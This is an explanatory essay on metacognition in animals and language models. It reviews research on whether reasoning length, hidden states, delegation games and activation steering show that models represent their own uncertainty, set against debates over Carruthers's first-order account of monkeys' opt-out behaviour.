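Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often over thousands of tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can use its earlier hedges and false starts as cues, just as any other reader could. Hampton describes an old memory experiment in which animals saw a light over the door that led to food, then had to wait before they could approach it. Some solved the task by staying turned towards the door, so they did not need to remember which one it was. Written reasoning can similarly serve as a record of a model's difficulties.

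The length of the reasoning is one such cue. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that five reasoning models tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.30. To control for differences between problems, *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared several attempts at the same problem by two small models. On average, wrong attempts were more than 5,000 tokens longer than right ones.

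How well response length predicts correctness depends on the model and the benchmark. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length predicted correctness on a set of maths problems with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models, but the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on a benchmark that the researchers had not used to fit the signal. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% at moderate lengths to 44% for the longest tenth of its responses, while the accuracy of QwQ and Qwen3 hardly changed with length.

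The content of the reasoning also helps predict whether an answer is correct. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared answers of similar length and found more repeated calculations and contradictions in the wrong ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, across ten models, the share of failed steps predicted correctness better than length did.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether such cues could account for a model's stated confidence. They asked a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before giving an answer and a percentage confidence. With no reasoning, its confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.851. GPT-4o-mini was then given only the reasoning, and its uncertainty about the answer predicted DeepSeek's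 errors almost as well, at 0.841.

Podolak and Verma's experiment shows that the visible text is enough to produce a confidence score about as good as the model's own. It does not establish their stronger conclusion that the model has no direct access to its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives before it can report any. On factual questions, the model's confidence reached 0.66 with no reasoning, so some information was available from the start. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently, and GPT-4o-mini may have known some of the answers itself.

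Reasoning can also create false confidence. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after brief reasoning. During longer reasoning, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and answered wrongly. More generally, wrong answers recurred more often in longer reasoning. The model may have treated its own repeated guess as evidence, much as people find a claim more believable after hearing it several times.

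### Predicting success from hidden states

If a model's hidden states predicted its success before the text contained any clues to it, that would suggest a more private source of information. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, looked for such a source in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. It runs each token through the same 48 layers four times.

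Kirin first posted the paper in July 2026 and described its main test as "strictly pre-answer". A later check showed that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion in the text that the probe read. In the November version, Kirin therefore added tests that use only the start of the reasoning, usually the first 48 tokens, and leave out answers that have already stated a conclusion. Most of the questions are small logic puzzles, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. The table shows how much the hidden states add to simpler predictors of success:

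| Test | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Gain from adding hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, first set | Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | +0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Logic, second set | Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | +0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Logic, second set | Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | +0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
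| GSM8K | Token probabilities and problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | +0.059 (−0.039 to 0.156) |
| Logic, related model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Token probabilities and question features | 0.689 | 0.653 | +0.021 (−0.034 to 0.076) |

The question features include the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. In the three tests whose baseline includes such features, the gain from hidden states is 0.06 or less and the interval contains zero. Hidden states may still add something, but these tests can't confirm it. For the second logic set, the result depends on how the software splits the questions for training, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 possible splits.

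Kirin held difficulty constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. In the second logic set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), so it was not only detecting hard questions. The same comparison gave 53% on GSM8K (45% to 61%) and 57% for the related model (46% to 67%), and both intervals include the 50% expected by chance.

Much of this information was also in the visible text. On the first logic set, a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences reached an AUROC of 0.641, and the probe scored 0.118 higher (0.032 to 0.206). But DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained to read the same text, reached 0.770, and the probe's score minus DeBERTa's was −0.012 (−0.081 to 0.054). DeBERTa did not match the probe reliably, because its score fell to 0.523 when Kirin marked each response by the first final answer it gave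 instead of the last. On pairs of answers to the same question in the second set, even the simple classifier did as well as the probe, at 75%.

Timing explains part of what the probe detected. In 78% of pairs from the second set, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of these pairs, but in only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model may have been hurrying towards a wrong answer. In *ShorterBetter*, by contrast, wrong attempts were longer, so neither speed nor slowness is a general sign of error.

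Kirin does not call the result introspection, because the probe reads the model from outside and nothing shows that the model uses that information. Pushing the hidden states in directions based on the probes did not make the model more accurate, but those experiments were small.

### Do such cues count against metacognition?

In *Focusing the uncertainty* (2009), Hampton favours a broad, functional definition of metacognition that covers several mechanisms, as long as researchers separate public from private ones. Allritz and colleagues argue that an animal that responds flexibly to its own hesitation may deserve to be called metacognitive, because psychologists apply that term to human confidence judgments even though these also draw on hesitation. In *A similar basis for judging confidence in monkeys and humans* (2019), Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon likewise point out that people often rely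 on rules of thumb instead of accessing their memories directly.

Using a behavioural cue is therefore compatible with metacognition, just as the history student's belief was about her own ability although it came from her marks. But using such a cue isn't in itself evidence of metacognition, since a rat can learn to decline after a two-second pause without any belief about its own performance. Using a private cue wouldn't establish metacognition either, since Hampton sees no reason why an animal's sense of its own memory should control behaviour by different rules than a light does.

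Reliance on behavioural cues counts against a claim of privileged access. If a language model's confidence depends on hedges in its reasoning, another reader can use the same hedges. The model might still interpret such cues in light of its own habits. For example, long reasoning is a sign of error for DeepSeek-R1 but not for Qwen3. A model that allowed for this would be using a fact about itself, but an outsider could learn the same fact from its past answers.

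An experimenter could test whether a model's stated confidence depends on visible cues by adding hedges to its reasoning, keeping the answer fixed, and asking how confident it is. *U-Space* (2026) describes a related test, in which researchers inserted increasingly long stretches of irrelevant counting before an unchanged answer to see how measures of uncertainty responded. If the model's stated confidence fell as the counting got longer, it would be making the same kind of mistake as the monkeys that bet on how clear a picture was.

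## Acting on uncertainty without representing it

The first-order explanations so far appeal only to a learned dislike of certain stimuli, a contest between response strengths, or the animal's reaction to its own hesitation. The philosopher Peter Carruthers credits monkeys with much more. He thinks they make flexible, controlled decisions without thinking about their own minds.

His explanation depends on the difference between being uncertain and representing that one is uncertain. Someone who is only 60% sure that the ice on a pond will hold her walks around the pond. Her uncertainty is about the ice, and it changes what she does. She might also notice that she is unsure, which would be a thought about herself, but she doesn't need that thought to avoid the ice.

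### How a hard choice comes to look bad

In 2008, Carruthers explained animals' choices through beliefs and desires of different strengths. Four years later, he and Brendan Ritchie gave emotion a central part in the explanation, and Carruthers and Williams defend that version. For a monkey that has to classify boxes as sparse or dense, it goes like this:

1. Beliefs and desires come in degrees. The monkey can believe strongly or weakly that a box is dense, and it can want food more than it dislikes a timeout.
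2. The monkey chooses by imagining each available action, anticipating the likely outcome and reacting emotionally to it. Psychologists call this prospection.
3. If a box is near the boundary, the monkey only weakly believes that it is dense, and only weakly that it is sparse. Whichever answer it imagines giving, a timeout seems fairly likely, so both answers feel bad.
4. Opting out leads straight to the next trial, so it feels neutral or mildly good.
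5. The monkey does what feels best, and on hard trials this is opting out.

These beliefs are about boxes, actions and timeouts, not about the monkey's uncertainty. But unlike the response strengths in Crystal and Foote's model, the monkey's feelings about each action depend on what it expects to happen. If it learned that errors were now punished more heavily, it should opt out more often without having to learn a new response to each box.

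The evidence for prospection comes mostly from research on people, so the second step is an assumption about monkeys. Smith's team found that rhesus monkeys opted out less well when another task occupied their attention. Carruthers can explain this, because imagining actions uses working memory. But monitoring one's own uncertainty would presumably take attention too.

People who do these tests usually say they opted out because they felt unsure, which some researchers treat as support for a metacognitive reading of the monkeys' behaviour. Carruthers and Williams accept that uncertainty guided these people's choices. However, people constantly interpret behaviour, including their own, and may only infer afterwards that they were unsure. Even if they noticed their uncertainty at the time, it could have caused the choice on its own. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people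 are poor at identifying which of their thoughts and feelings made them act. These points make the reports weak evidence for metacognition, but they aren't evidence against it, since an unreliable explanation may still be true.

The same account applies to memory tests. A person might say, "If I could remember the picture, I took the test." Carruthers suggests that the monkeys follow a simpler rule, which is to take the test if a particular picture was on the screen and otherwise decline. To follow it, a monkey has to search its memory, but only to find out what was on the screen, not whether it remembers. It would decline whether it had forgotten the picture or never seen one. Hampton's monkeys did tend to decline in both cases, though a monkey that knew it had no memory of a picture would have done the same.

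### Capuchins and the cost of guessing

The six capuchins that Beran, Smith and colleagues tested in 2009 hardly ever skipped a hard trial, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lack the metacognition that macaques have. Carruthers and Ritchie proposed instead that capuchins are less sensitive to risk, partly because they forage differently. In the 2009 test, a capuchin that guessed would get food half the time.

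A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let food be worth 1 to the animal, a timeout cost *c*, and opting out be worth 0. A pure guess among *n* options is then worth

1/*n* − (1 − 1/*n*) × *c*,

and opting out is better when *c* is greater than 1/(*n* − 1). With two options, a timeout has to be worse than food is good. With six, it only has to be a fifth as bad. A capuchin for which *c* is 0.5 should therefore guess between two options but opt out among six.

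In 2016, Beran and colleagues gave capuchins a task with six items, in which a guess succeeds less than 20% of the time. Carruthers and Williams report that the animals began to opt out adaptively, and think this confirms that capuchins are less sensitive to risk.

The earlier 90-second timeouts complicate this explanation. They should have made *c* much larger, yet five of the six capuchins still hardly ever skipped. For the explanation to fit both results, even a 90-second timeout must have bothered these animals less than the food attracted them, while timeouts in the six-item task must have bothered the animals at least a fifth as much as the food attracted them. This is possible if capuchins care much more about the chance of food than about lost time, but nobody had measured *c* independently.

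Other accounts can explain the change. An animal that guesses among six items gets more timeouts, and simple learning from these would weaken its tendency to answer. A capuchin that knew it was unsure might see no reason to act on this until guessing led to more timeouts. The six-item result is therefore better evidence against the old argument from species differences than for risk appraisal. It shows that an animal may fail to opt out because it gains too little by doing so, whether or not it can represent its uncertainty.

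### Opting out compared with reporting confidence

Carruthers's account predicts that people who have difficulty thinking about mental states should still opt out sensibly, because opting out doesn't require such thoughts, but should be worse at judging how confident to be. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested this in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019). They compared autistic adults with a group matched for age, sex and IQ, because autistic people tend to have difficulty with mindreading, which means working out what others think and feel.

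He holds that people know their own minds by using the same mindreading ability they use to understand others. Rival theories say that self-knowledge is a separate ability, or that it came first and mindreading developed from it. Monkeys matter to this dispute because, as Nicholson and colleagues note, there is no evidence that macaques represent what other macaques know. If macaques represent their own uncertainty, they can't be doing it by mindreading.

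The participants completed an opt-out task, an explicit confidence task and two standard mindreading tests. If opting out and reporting confidence both depend on representing one's own uncertainty, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Nicholson and colleagues argue that this prediction holds even if opting out uses only a nonconceptual signal, provided people draw on that signal when they report their confidence.

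The team found almost no correlation between the two tasks, and autistic participants did worse only on the confidence task. Mindreading scores were related to accuracy in the confidence task but not to performance in the opt-out task. Carruthers had predicted this pattern.

A near-zero correlation can also have more mundane causes. In a group of 25 people, for example, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.4. Measurement noise also weakens the observed correlation. If only half the variation in each score reflected a stable ability, the scores would correlate at about 0.5 even if the abilities were perfectly correlated. People may also differ in how willing they are to risk an error, which could affect how they opt out without affecting how well they judge their confidence.

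A second study avoids some of these problems by changing the task conditions as well as comparing individuals. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) replaced the opt-out task with a gambling task like the one in which monkeys bet tokens on their answers. The first experiment compared 25 autistic children and adolescents with 25 others. The autistic group's confidence judgments were less accurate than the other group's, but its bets were not.

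In the second experiment, adults did the same two tasks, with or without a simultaneous task that required mindreading. The mindreading task made their confidence judgments less accurate but did not affect their bets. A third experiment used other secondary tasks to test whether any distraction would have the same effect. The results suggest that explicit confidence judgments share resources with mindreading and that betting does not.

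They don't settle whether betting involves metacognition, since opting out and betting could still rely on a separate monitoring capacity. Carruthers and Williams see little reason to believe in one, and add that anyone who does can no longer treat the monkeys' ability as a first step towards explicit human self-awareness. This last point seems too strong, since an early ability can contribute to the evolution of a later one even if the two now work separately.

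The gambling task also needs a different first-order explanation from the opt-out task, because the subject bets after answering. Nicholson and colleagues suggest that an easy judgment produces a good feeling, which makes a risky bet more attractive, and that a difficult judgment has the opposite effect. They count awareness that a process is easy as metacognitive, but not the ease itself. If they are right about the feelings, an unrelated treat just before the bet should also make a monkey more likely to choose the risky bet, whether or not its answer was correct.

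### Replies from Smith's group

In *Metacognition is prior*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009) criticize Carruthers for relying on the field's oldest experiments. They point to the 2006 study with deferred and rearranged feedback, in which one monkey's decisions to opt out depended on where it had put the boundary between sparse and dense. They also cite their own later work, in which monkeys moved between tasks.

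These experiments are a problem for the view that the animals had learned to avoid particular stimuli, but Carruthers doesn't hold that view. On his account, a monkey that puts the boundary in the wrong place will have its weakest beliefs about boxes near where it put the boundary, so answering will seem riskiest for those boxes and it will opt out of them. It only has to know that errors lead to timeouts, not which boxes have led to them.

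Couchman and colleagues have a better objection to the 2008 version of the theory, in which Carruthers proposed a "gate-keeping" mechanism. This mechanism stops an animal from acting when two conflicting plans are almost equally strong, and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues reply that a mechanism is already second-order if it assesses the products of first-order thinking and changes the animal's strategy as a result.

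The gatekeeper is second-order in that it controls other processes, but it may not represent them. A mechanism can compare the strengths of two plans and block both when the difference is small, just as a thermostat can compare two temperatures. The comparison would need some further role to give us reason to say that it represents the animal as undecided. Risk appraisal also makes the gatekeeper unnecessary in an opt-out task, because a bad feeling about both answers is enough to make the animal opt out.

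### What the uncertainty is about

Carruthers and Ritchie asked whether an uncertain animal feels bad about the chance of being wrong or about the chance of missing a reward. Proust, who defends procedural metacognition, argues that animals track both, and describes three things they have to learn: how well they generally do at a type of task, how their chance of success varies from trial to trial, and how sure they need to be before answering is worthwhile.

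Some of Proust's evidence comes from an experiment in which monkeys earned tokens by classifying boxes correctly and lost all their tokens after an error. Before classifying a box, they could exchange their tokens for food, but this triggered a timeout. They often made the exchange when they were unsure. She concludes that they combined uncertainty with the possible loss.

Risk appraisal also predicts this. With five tokens at stake, a 40% chance of error means an expected loss of two tokens, and a 10% chance means an expected loss of half a token. The monkey needs to combine the stake with the strength of its belief about the box, but this doesn't show that it represents the belief itself.

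Experiments by Adam Kepecs and colleagues are harder to explain. Rats identified the main smell in a mixture and then waited several seconds for a reward, but they could give up and start again. Even when the mixture was the same, the rats were more likely to give up after a wrong choice than after a right one. The activity of about 20% of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice was correct.

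According to Proust, this activity varied with the accuracy of the choice and couldn't readily be explained by the rat's past rewards for each smell. But the same smell could seem stronger to the rat on some trials than on others, and a rat with only a faint impression of the winning component would have less reason to expect a reward. An expectation based on that impression could vary with accuracy without being about the rat's own decision.

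Separating the two would require a task in which being right and being rewarded do not always occur together. Studies of curiosity come close to this. In them, some animals choose an option that signals a few seconds early whether food is coming, even though choosing it doesn't affect whether the food arrives and makes the eventual portion smaller. Proust notes that Carruthers now accepts that information itself can be rewarding, and she argues that this brings his view close to hers.

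The remaining disagreement is about what the animal wants. Carruthers and Williams treat curiosity as an attitude towards a question, such as where the food is. An animal with this attitude wants the answer, and doesn't have to represent its own ignorance. Proust asks how the animal could recognise a gap in its information without assessing it against some standard. Carruthers can answer that the missing information triggers the search directly, but he then has to explain how animals search more when they are less sure. A graded signal could explain this, but the two sides would disagree about whether the signal is about the world or about the animal's grasp of it.

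### The same decision in a language model

For a language model, we can write the decision down exactly. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and passing scores 0. If the model's most probable answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

Answering is better than passing when *p* is above one half.

Suppose the model is asked which planet the moon Larissa orbits, and the token probabilities are 40% for Neptune, 30% for Uranus, 20% for Saturn and 10% for Jupiter. If we treat these as degrees of belief, the expected score for "Neptune" is −0.2, so the model should pass. The calculation uses a 40% belief that Larissa orbits Neptune and the scores for right and wrong answers. Like the walker's decision about the ice, it doesn't include the premise "I am uncertain".

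The rule is also simple enough for a network to follow without calculating *p*. The top answer has a probability above one half exactly when *e* raised to its logit is greater than the sum of *e* raised to each of the other logits. The model can therefore answer whenever the top logit is greater than the logarithm of that sum. In the first section's example, where the logits were 4, 2, 1 and 1, the model answers because 4 is greater than about 2.55. The network would need to combine the logits, but it wouldn't need a separate variable for how uncertain it is.

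Different payoffs move the threshold. If a right answer scores *R*, a wrong answer loses *L* and passing scores *s*, the model should answer when

*p* > (*L* + *s*) / (*R* + *L*).

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 3 moves the threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. So a model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt isn't just passing whenever its best answer is weaker than a "pass" response of constant strength. But the adjustment isn't evidence that the model represents its own uncertainty, because risk appraisal predicts the same change. The next section describes experiments on whether models' confidence drives their choices in this way.

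Token probabilities are a convenient but imperfect measure of a model's degrees of belief. If someone asks a model to imitate a student who mixes up Neptune and Uranus, "Uranus" may become very probable even though the model's information about Larissa hasn't changed. Token probabilities can also be badly calibrated. If answers with a probability of 60% are right only 45% of the time, the model loses a tenth of a point on average for each such answer. Training could correct this by raising the threshold, without requiring the model to represent itself as overconfident.

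### When the rule uses entropy

The rule above depends only on the most probable answer. A model might instead pass whenever the entropy of its answers is high, which is a different rule:

| Probabilities of the four answers | Expected score for the top answer | Better choice | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81%, 11%, 4%, 4% | +0.62 | Answer | 0.97 bits |
| 52%, 16%, 16%, 16% | +0.04 | Answer | 1.76 bits |
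| 48%, 48%, 2%, 2% | −0.04 | Pass | 1.24 bits |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | −0.20 | Pass | 1.85 bits |

A model that passed whenever entropy was above 1.5 bits would get the middle two cases wrong. It would pass on the question where answering has a small advantage and answer the question where passing has a small advantage. Researchers could use such cases to test which of the two quantities a model's choices follow. The philosophical question is whether a model that follows entropy is already representing its own state.

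There is a good case that it is. Larissa orbits one planet, so the spread over four candidates exists only in the model's beliefs, and another model with better information would have lower entropy for the same question. If training had produced an internal signal because it varied with entropy, and the model used it to decide when to pass, the signal would carry information about the model's beliefs and have the function of carrying it. Many philosophers think this is enough for representation. The signal could also be wrong. If a fault raised it while the answer probabilities stayed the same, the model would pass as though it were unsure when it wasn't.

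This argument doesn't require the model to have a concept of uncertainty, because Carruthers and Williams themselves allow nonconceptual representations of one's own states. Entropy also isn't a merely physiological state like hunger, which Crystal and Foote exclude, because it summarises the model's degrees of belief, and those are cognitive if anything in the model is.

The opposing argument is that depending on degrees of belief doesn't make a decision metacognitive, because every decision under uncertainty depends on them. The walker avoids the pond at 60% and would cross it at 99%, but her choice isn't a thought about her beliefs. Entropy is only a more complicated function of the same numbers. If using entropy counted as representing those numbers, it would be hard to explain why using *p* did not, and every gambler, human or animal, would be metacognitive. By the same reasoning, almost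 every computation in a neural network would be about the network's own states, since those computations use its hidden states.

A defender of this view can also say that the signal represents something about the world. High entropy could mean that any of several planets might be the answer, or that answering isn't worth the risk. Either would explain why the model passes. The signal varies with both the model's beliefs and the risk of losing a point, and the fact that it controls passing doesn't favour the reading on which it represents the beliefs over the one on which it represents the risk.

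The case for self-representation is stronger if the model computes entropy as a separate signal and uses it for several purposes. For example, the same signal might make the model pass, lower its stated confidence, and lead it to consult another model whose entropy on that question is lower. A judgment that answering is a bad bet would explain the passing but not the choice of which model to consult, which depends on comparing the models' information. A model that only compares its top logit with the others has no such signal, and risk appraisal can fully explain its choices.

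## Opt-out and delegation experiments with language models

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out tests used with animals to find out whether language models act on their own confidence. The paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, measures models' choices and disregards their self-descriptions, since a model trained on human writing can imitate human introspection.

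### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model reads a question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt opens with a made-up earlier round of 50 questions, including feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy.

Before the game, each model took a baseline test, the equivalent of forced trials, answering the questions without a teammate. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ackerman prepared multiple-choice and short-answer versions of both. The models were released between February 2024 and August 2025, so all of them are well behind today's. Their baseline accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on the multiple-choice questions and from 9% to 42% on the short-answer questions.

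If a model uses its own confidence, it should delegate the questions it finds hard. One way to check is to correlate whether the model got a question right in the baseline test with whether it chose to answer it in the game. However, a model can be confident in a wrong answer, and choosing to answer would then look like a mistake even though the choice followed its confidence. Such cases were common, since the baseline probability of a model's top answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also correlated the decision with the entropy of the baseline probabilities over the answer options. This second measure works only for multiple-choice questions and for models that return token probabilities.

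Both measures are partial correlations, which remove whatever the two quantities share with certain features of the question. With a single feature *z*, the partial correlation of *x* and *y* is

(*r*xy − *r*xz × *r*yz) / √((1 − *r*xz²) × (1 − *r*yz²)).

If entropy and delegation correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.5 with question length, their partial correlation controlling for length is only 0.2.

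The features included the question's length, subject, answer type and share of non-alphabetic characters. For GPQA they also included human ratings of difficulty. For models that returned token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This estimate is a useful control because it captures what the model has learned about which questions people find hard, rather than which ones the model itself tends to get wrong.

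### What the decisions followed

Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation with baseline correctness was 0.3, so correctness accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation that the controls left unexplained. For entropy, the highest was close to 0.5, or about 25%. Newer models tended to do better on both measures, but few showed an effect with correctness on all four sets.

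The stronger correlation with entropy suggests that the decisions tracked how strongly a model favored one answer more closely than whether that answer was right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* reports a similar pattern in models trained to predict their own accuracy. On questions far from the training data, their confidence tracked output consistency better than accuracy. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they see reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

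Surface cues were often as good as correctness or entropy at predicting delegation, and sometimes better. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction, with models delegating more on questions they were more likely to get right, or less on questions they were more likely to get wrong. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions. This would not happen if delegation tracked the model's own accuracy, but it might if the model had learned from its training text that exact figures are hard to remember.

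Some models were strongly biased against delegating. OpenAI's models rarely delegated as much as they should have, and some models delegated too little even when the teammate had got everything right in the earlier round. When models chose to answer, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, so the confidence measured at baseline was an imperfect guide to their confidence during the game.

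A model can match its own baseline score by never delegating, and its teammate's score by always delegating. Delegation is useful only if the team beats both scores, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

Ackerman also tried simpler designs. In one, the model only rated its confidence. These ratings depended more on surface cues than the delegation decisions did, and usually less on entropy. In another, the Pass Game, the model gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one and scored zero for passing. Passing was more closely related to the model's estimate of how hard people would find the question than delegating was. Adding a teammate therefore seems to reduce reliance on common ideas of difficulty, though it doesn't remove it.

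The controls rule out the measured features as a full explanation of the delegation decisions, but they can't rule out unmeasured ones. Response competition also remains a possible explanation in the multiple-choice game, where the token for delegating is an alternative to the answer letters.

### Deciding before answering

To address this last problem, Ackerman ran a version in which the model first output only a token meaning "answer" or "delegate". If it chose to answer, it then received the question again and answered it. The decisions still generally correlated with baseline entropy, but less strongly than in the main game.

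Direct competition can't explain this result, because the model chooses between two tokens, neither of which is an answer. The weaker effect may mean competition contributed to the original result, but Ackerman suggests the awkward instructions may have confused the models. The test also covered only models that had done well in the main game, and a group selected for high scores tends to score lower the second time even if the task stays the same.

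The possible answers could still affect the decision indirectly, because the model reads them before deciding and its hidden states may already strongly favour one. Training could have linked such a state to the token for "answer", as Crystal and Foote's extended model links a strong memory to the symbol for "take the test". A closer copy of Hampton's design would show the model the question without its options, ask for a decision, and only then reveal the options.

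Removing the answer tokens leaves the cues in the question intact, so any unmeasured feature of the wording that makes a model delegate in the main game can have the same effect here.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model is given a question from the baseline test and told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong. To succeed, it must choose a different answer without seeing the previous one.

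A change of wording can alter an answer by itself. In a neutral control, the message says instead that the response was lost in transmission and asks the model to choose again. The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers, as a share of the largest possible increase:

(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control).

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the control and 44% in the game would score 0.3. Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

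Ackerman tested three other strategies that could raise the score:

- **Choosing at random.** The new answers to questions that the model originally got wrong should then be no more accurate than chance. In nearly every model they were more accurate.
- **Choosing an implausible option.** The model should then have no preference for the option that it ranked second at baseline. Most models did prefer it, but the test could not exclude this strategy for several others.
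- **Adding noise.** The probabilities should then be more spread out than at baseline. This was true of Grok 3 and Qwen 3, among others.

Only the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all three tests on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in its non-thinking mode, passed all three only on GPQA. An interim report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives figures for four models. If a model that changed its answer picked among the three remaining options with equal probability, it would pick its original second choice 33% of the time.

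| Model | New answer was the old second choice: science | Facts | Change in entropy: science | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 71% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 61% | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Grok 3 | 71% | 61% | +0.10 | +0.18 |

These tests leave another first-order explanation open. A student who hears that her answer was wrong may conclude that the obvious option is a trap, without recalling what she wrote. A model could likewise make whichever option looks best less probable, so that it usually chooses its second choice without needing to add noise.

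This explanation also fits a finding that puzzled Ackerman. Models changed their answers more often when their baseline entropy was high, whereas someone who could predict her own answer should avoid it most reliably when she is sure of it. Suppose the message lowers the top option's logit by 2. The model then switches to another answer if that option led by 1, but repeats its original answer if it led by 4.

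One could test the explanation by telling the model that *another* student's answer was wrong. A model that only avoids the obvious option should change its answer about as often as before, but one that uses a prediction of its own answer should do so less often, because the message is no longer about that answer.

### A perceptual test

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, stayed closer to the original animal experiments. They studied vision language models, which process images as well as text, and deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn from rewards. Both had to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. They were rewarded for correct choices and punished for errors, and they could decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined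 as similarity varied and found limited evidence that they monitor their own uncertainty.

This measure tests only the first of the two criteria for animals, and a system could meet that criterion by learning that similar pairs tend to bring punishment. This explanation is particularly plausible for the reinforcement learning agents, because the experiment trains them in a way that would produce such a habit. The task does avoid one difficulty with quiz questions, because human writing contains few clues about which artificial stimuli are hard to tell apart.

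### Changing the internal signal

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues tried to show that confidence causes abstention. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA. The models first had to pick one of four options. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match actual accuracy. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

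GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth response available, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right, a chosen-forced advantage of 5.4 points. Dividing that advantage by 0.566 gives an estimated accuracy gap of about 9.5 points between the questions it answered and those it declined. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it would therefore have got about 60% of the declined questions right. So it was somewhat selective, but it declined a great many questions it would have answered correctly.

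Kumaran and colleagues compared GPT-4o's confidence with three other predictors of abstention: how often the model got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders, how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text, and a numerical summary of the question's meaning. When they included all of these in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other.

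The first comparison is the most informative, because it shows that abstention did not depend only on how hard a question generally was for GPT-4o. The summary of meaning is a weaker control, because it kept only 23% of the variation in the original encoding and so could have missed many cues to difficulty.

The prompt also makes the fifth response ambiguous. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and told the model to choose the fifth response if it saw no clearly correct answer. A model could take this response to mean "none of the above", which is a judgment about the options rather than about its own knowledge.

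The researchers then used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, adding a vector to its hidden states while it ran. The vector was the model's average hidden state on 25 questions where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining, minus its average on 25 questions where the margin was small. On 500 other questions, they added the vector to steer the model towards high confidence or subtracted it to steer towards low confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without steering, 66.5% at full strength towards low confidence, and 7.0% at full strength towards high confidence.

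This is strong evidence that something the vector represents controls abstention, but it may not be confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by how far the best answer beat the option to abstain, so the model was closer to abstaining on the small-margin questions. The vector could therefore carry the tendency to abstain as well as, or instead of, a signal about answer quality.

Kumaran and colleagues' analysis of how the steering worked has the same ambiguity. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, but response competition would involve the same shift. They attribute another 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention.

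The steering also affected how readily the model answered more than how selectively it did so. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that about 51% of the additional answers were correct.

In a final phase, researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its original confidence still predicted its choices. But it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

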